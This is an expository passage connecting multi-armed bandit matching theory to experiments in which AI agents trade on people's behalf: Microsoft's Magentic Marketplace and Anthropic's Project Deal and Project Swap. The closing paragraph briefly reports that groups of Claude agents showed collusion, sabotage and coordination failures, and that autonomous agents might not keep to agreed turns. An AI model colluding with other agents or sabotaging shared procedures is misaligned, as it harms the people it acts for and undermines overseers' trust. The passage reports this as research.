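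In the bandit model, the jobseekers are the players and the job posts are the arms. Some of the new arms accept nobody. A jobseeker who hears nothing can't tell whether a rival got the job or nobody was ever going to be hired, much as a radio device that can't detect collisions can't tell a busy channel from a bad one. Most matching-market methods avoid this problem by assuming that an arm always accepts someone if anyone approaches it. Under CA-UCB, for example, an arm that never hires would always look idle, so players would never rule it out, and their confidence bounds for it would never fall.

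The experiment took place in mid-2023, when few people used such tools. Applicants now have them too. Cui, Dias and Ye cite a 45% rise in job applications that LinkedIn reported in 2025, which many observers attribute largely to generative AI. That figure alone does not show how much of the rise came from AI and how much from other causes, such as a weak labour market. If AI is the main cause, Arnosti and colleagues' model predicts that employers will bear more of the loss where jobs are plentiful, and applicants will bear more where jobs are scarce.

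### When the fastest offer wins

AI systems can also do the searching and bargaining. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models acted for both sides. Each customer's agent had one request to fill, such as a meal with particular dishes from a restaurant with parking. It searched the listings, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants, all invented.

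A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. If a meal costs $20 on average, buying a suitable one for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. Buying the same meal at a restaurant without the required parking leaves the customer $18 worse off, so customers benefit from checking a few alternatives before buying.

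When given the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. When the agents had to write their own search queries and page through the results, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities.

But every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast response had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good offer.

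When several restaurants compete for one customer who needs only one meal, the matching model assumes that the customer takes the offer they rank highest. The guarantees of stability depend on this rule for collisions. If the customer instead takes the first acceptable offer, a slower restaurant with a better offer is left out, and it forms a blocking pair with the customer. This can happen even when nobody is wrong about their own preferences. Restaurants also learn that answering quickly pays better than improving the food or lowering the price.

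Gale-Shapley avoids the problem because its acceptances are provisional. In Das and Kamenica's dating simulation, stability was much rarer when people had to answer each offer before seeing the next. A marketplace could similarly hold all proposals until a deadline, though an agent might then favour whichever it read first.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable restaurants, so the first proposal to arrive is more likely to be a bad one.

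This looks more like a failure of exploration than of coordination, because the agents often stopped looking too soon, as a greedy bandit player does. The customers barely competed with one another, since their simulated orders differed enough that a proposal tailored to one would not satisfy another, so the experiment shows little about collisions between buyers. It also used models from 2025, and Bansal and colleagues think the harm from longer lists may come from the agents' limitations and the experiment's design rather than from agent markets as such.

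### Claude agents trading for office staff

Buyers competed in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude then did all the trading without further instructions from their owners, with $100 to spend per person. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each item could go to only one buyer, and the market gave agents turns at random, so an agent couldn't win simply by replying faster.

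Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, on average half the agents used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. One lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through a Haiku agent and for $65 through an Opus agent, after several buyers bid up the price.

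People whose agents got them worse deals hardly noticed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

In bandit models, players usually all run the same algorithm. In Project Deal, some players are more skilled than others, which is a source of inequality that bandit models leave out. A less skilled player that doesn't notice it is doing worse has no reason to change its method.

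Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then pitched the book and bargained with other people's agents on an open trading floor, aiming to get a book its owner would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

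An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent had about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. A bandit player would reach the same accuracy on two arms 0.1 apart, with noise of variance one, after about 16 tries of each. The methods with guarantees against the player-optimal matching need thousands of tries before they commit to a partner. Unlike those tries, the chat provides information without using up a match, as an interview does in the two-sided models.

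The market fell short of what was possible mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Anthropic found that they traded well given the information they had. This fits the theory that one player's error can harm another. The setting resembles Lin's housing market, with books in place of houses. If Ana wants Ben's book, Ben wants Carla's and Carla wants Ana's, a three-way trade gives everyone their favourite. But if Ana's agent mistakenly thinks she prefers Carla's book, Ana and Carla swap. Carla still gets her favourite, while Ben keeps his own book even though his agent made no mistake.

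Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Someone sending an agent to such a market can therefore improve its bargaining by using a better model, but if the agent has misunderstood what its owner likes, it may only bargain more effectively for a book the owner doesn't want.

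Each re-run starts a variation of the same market rather than continuing it, so an agent doesn't get a book, hear what its owner thought of it and choose differently the next time. The customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace likewise had a single request each. These experiments can therefore test how agents compete when they are unsure what people want, but not whether regret grows with log T or whether a wrong belief like p3's in Liu, Mania and Jordan's three-player market would persist. A closer test would have the same agents compete repeatedly for the same partners, with feedback after every match.

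The theory also assumes that players follow an agreed procedure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result. They had more trouble with long-lived peers that had their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is the position of rival players in a decentralised market. Unlike a program that only carries out explore-then-Gale-Shapley, an agent that decides for itself how to pursue its owner's interests may not keep to its turn on the rota. Kong and Li showed that a player can gain by claiming to be undecided and staying on the rota.
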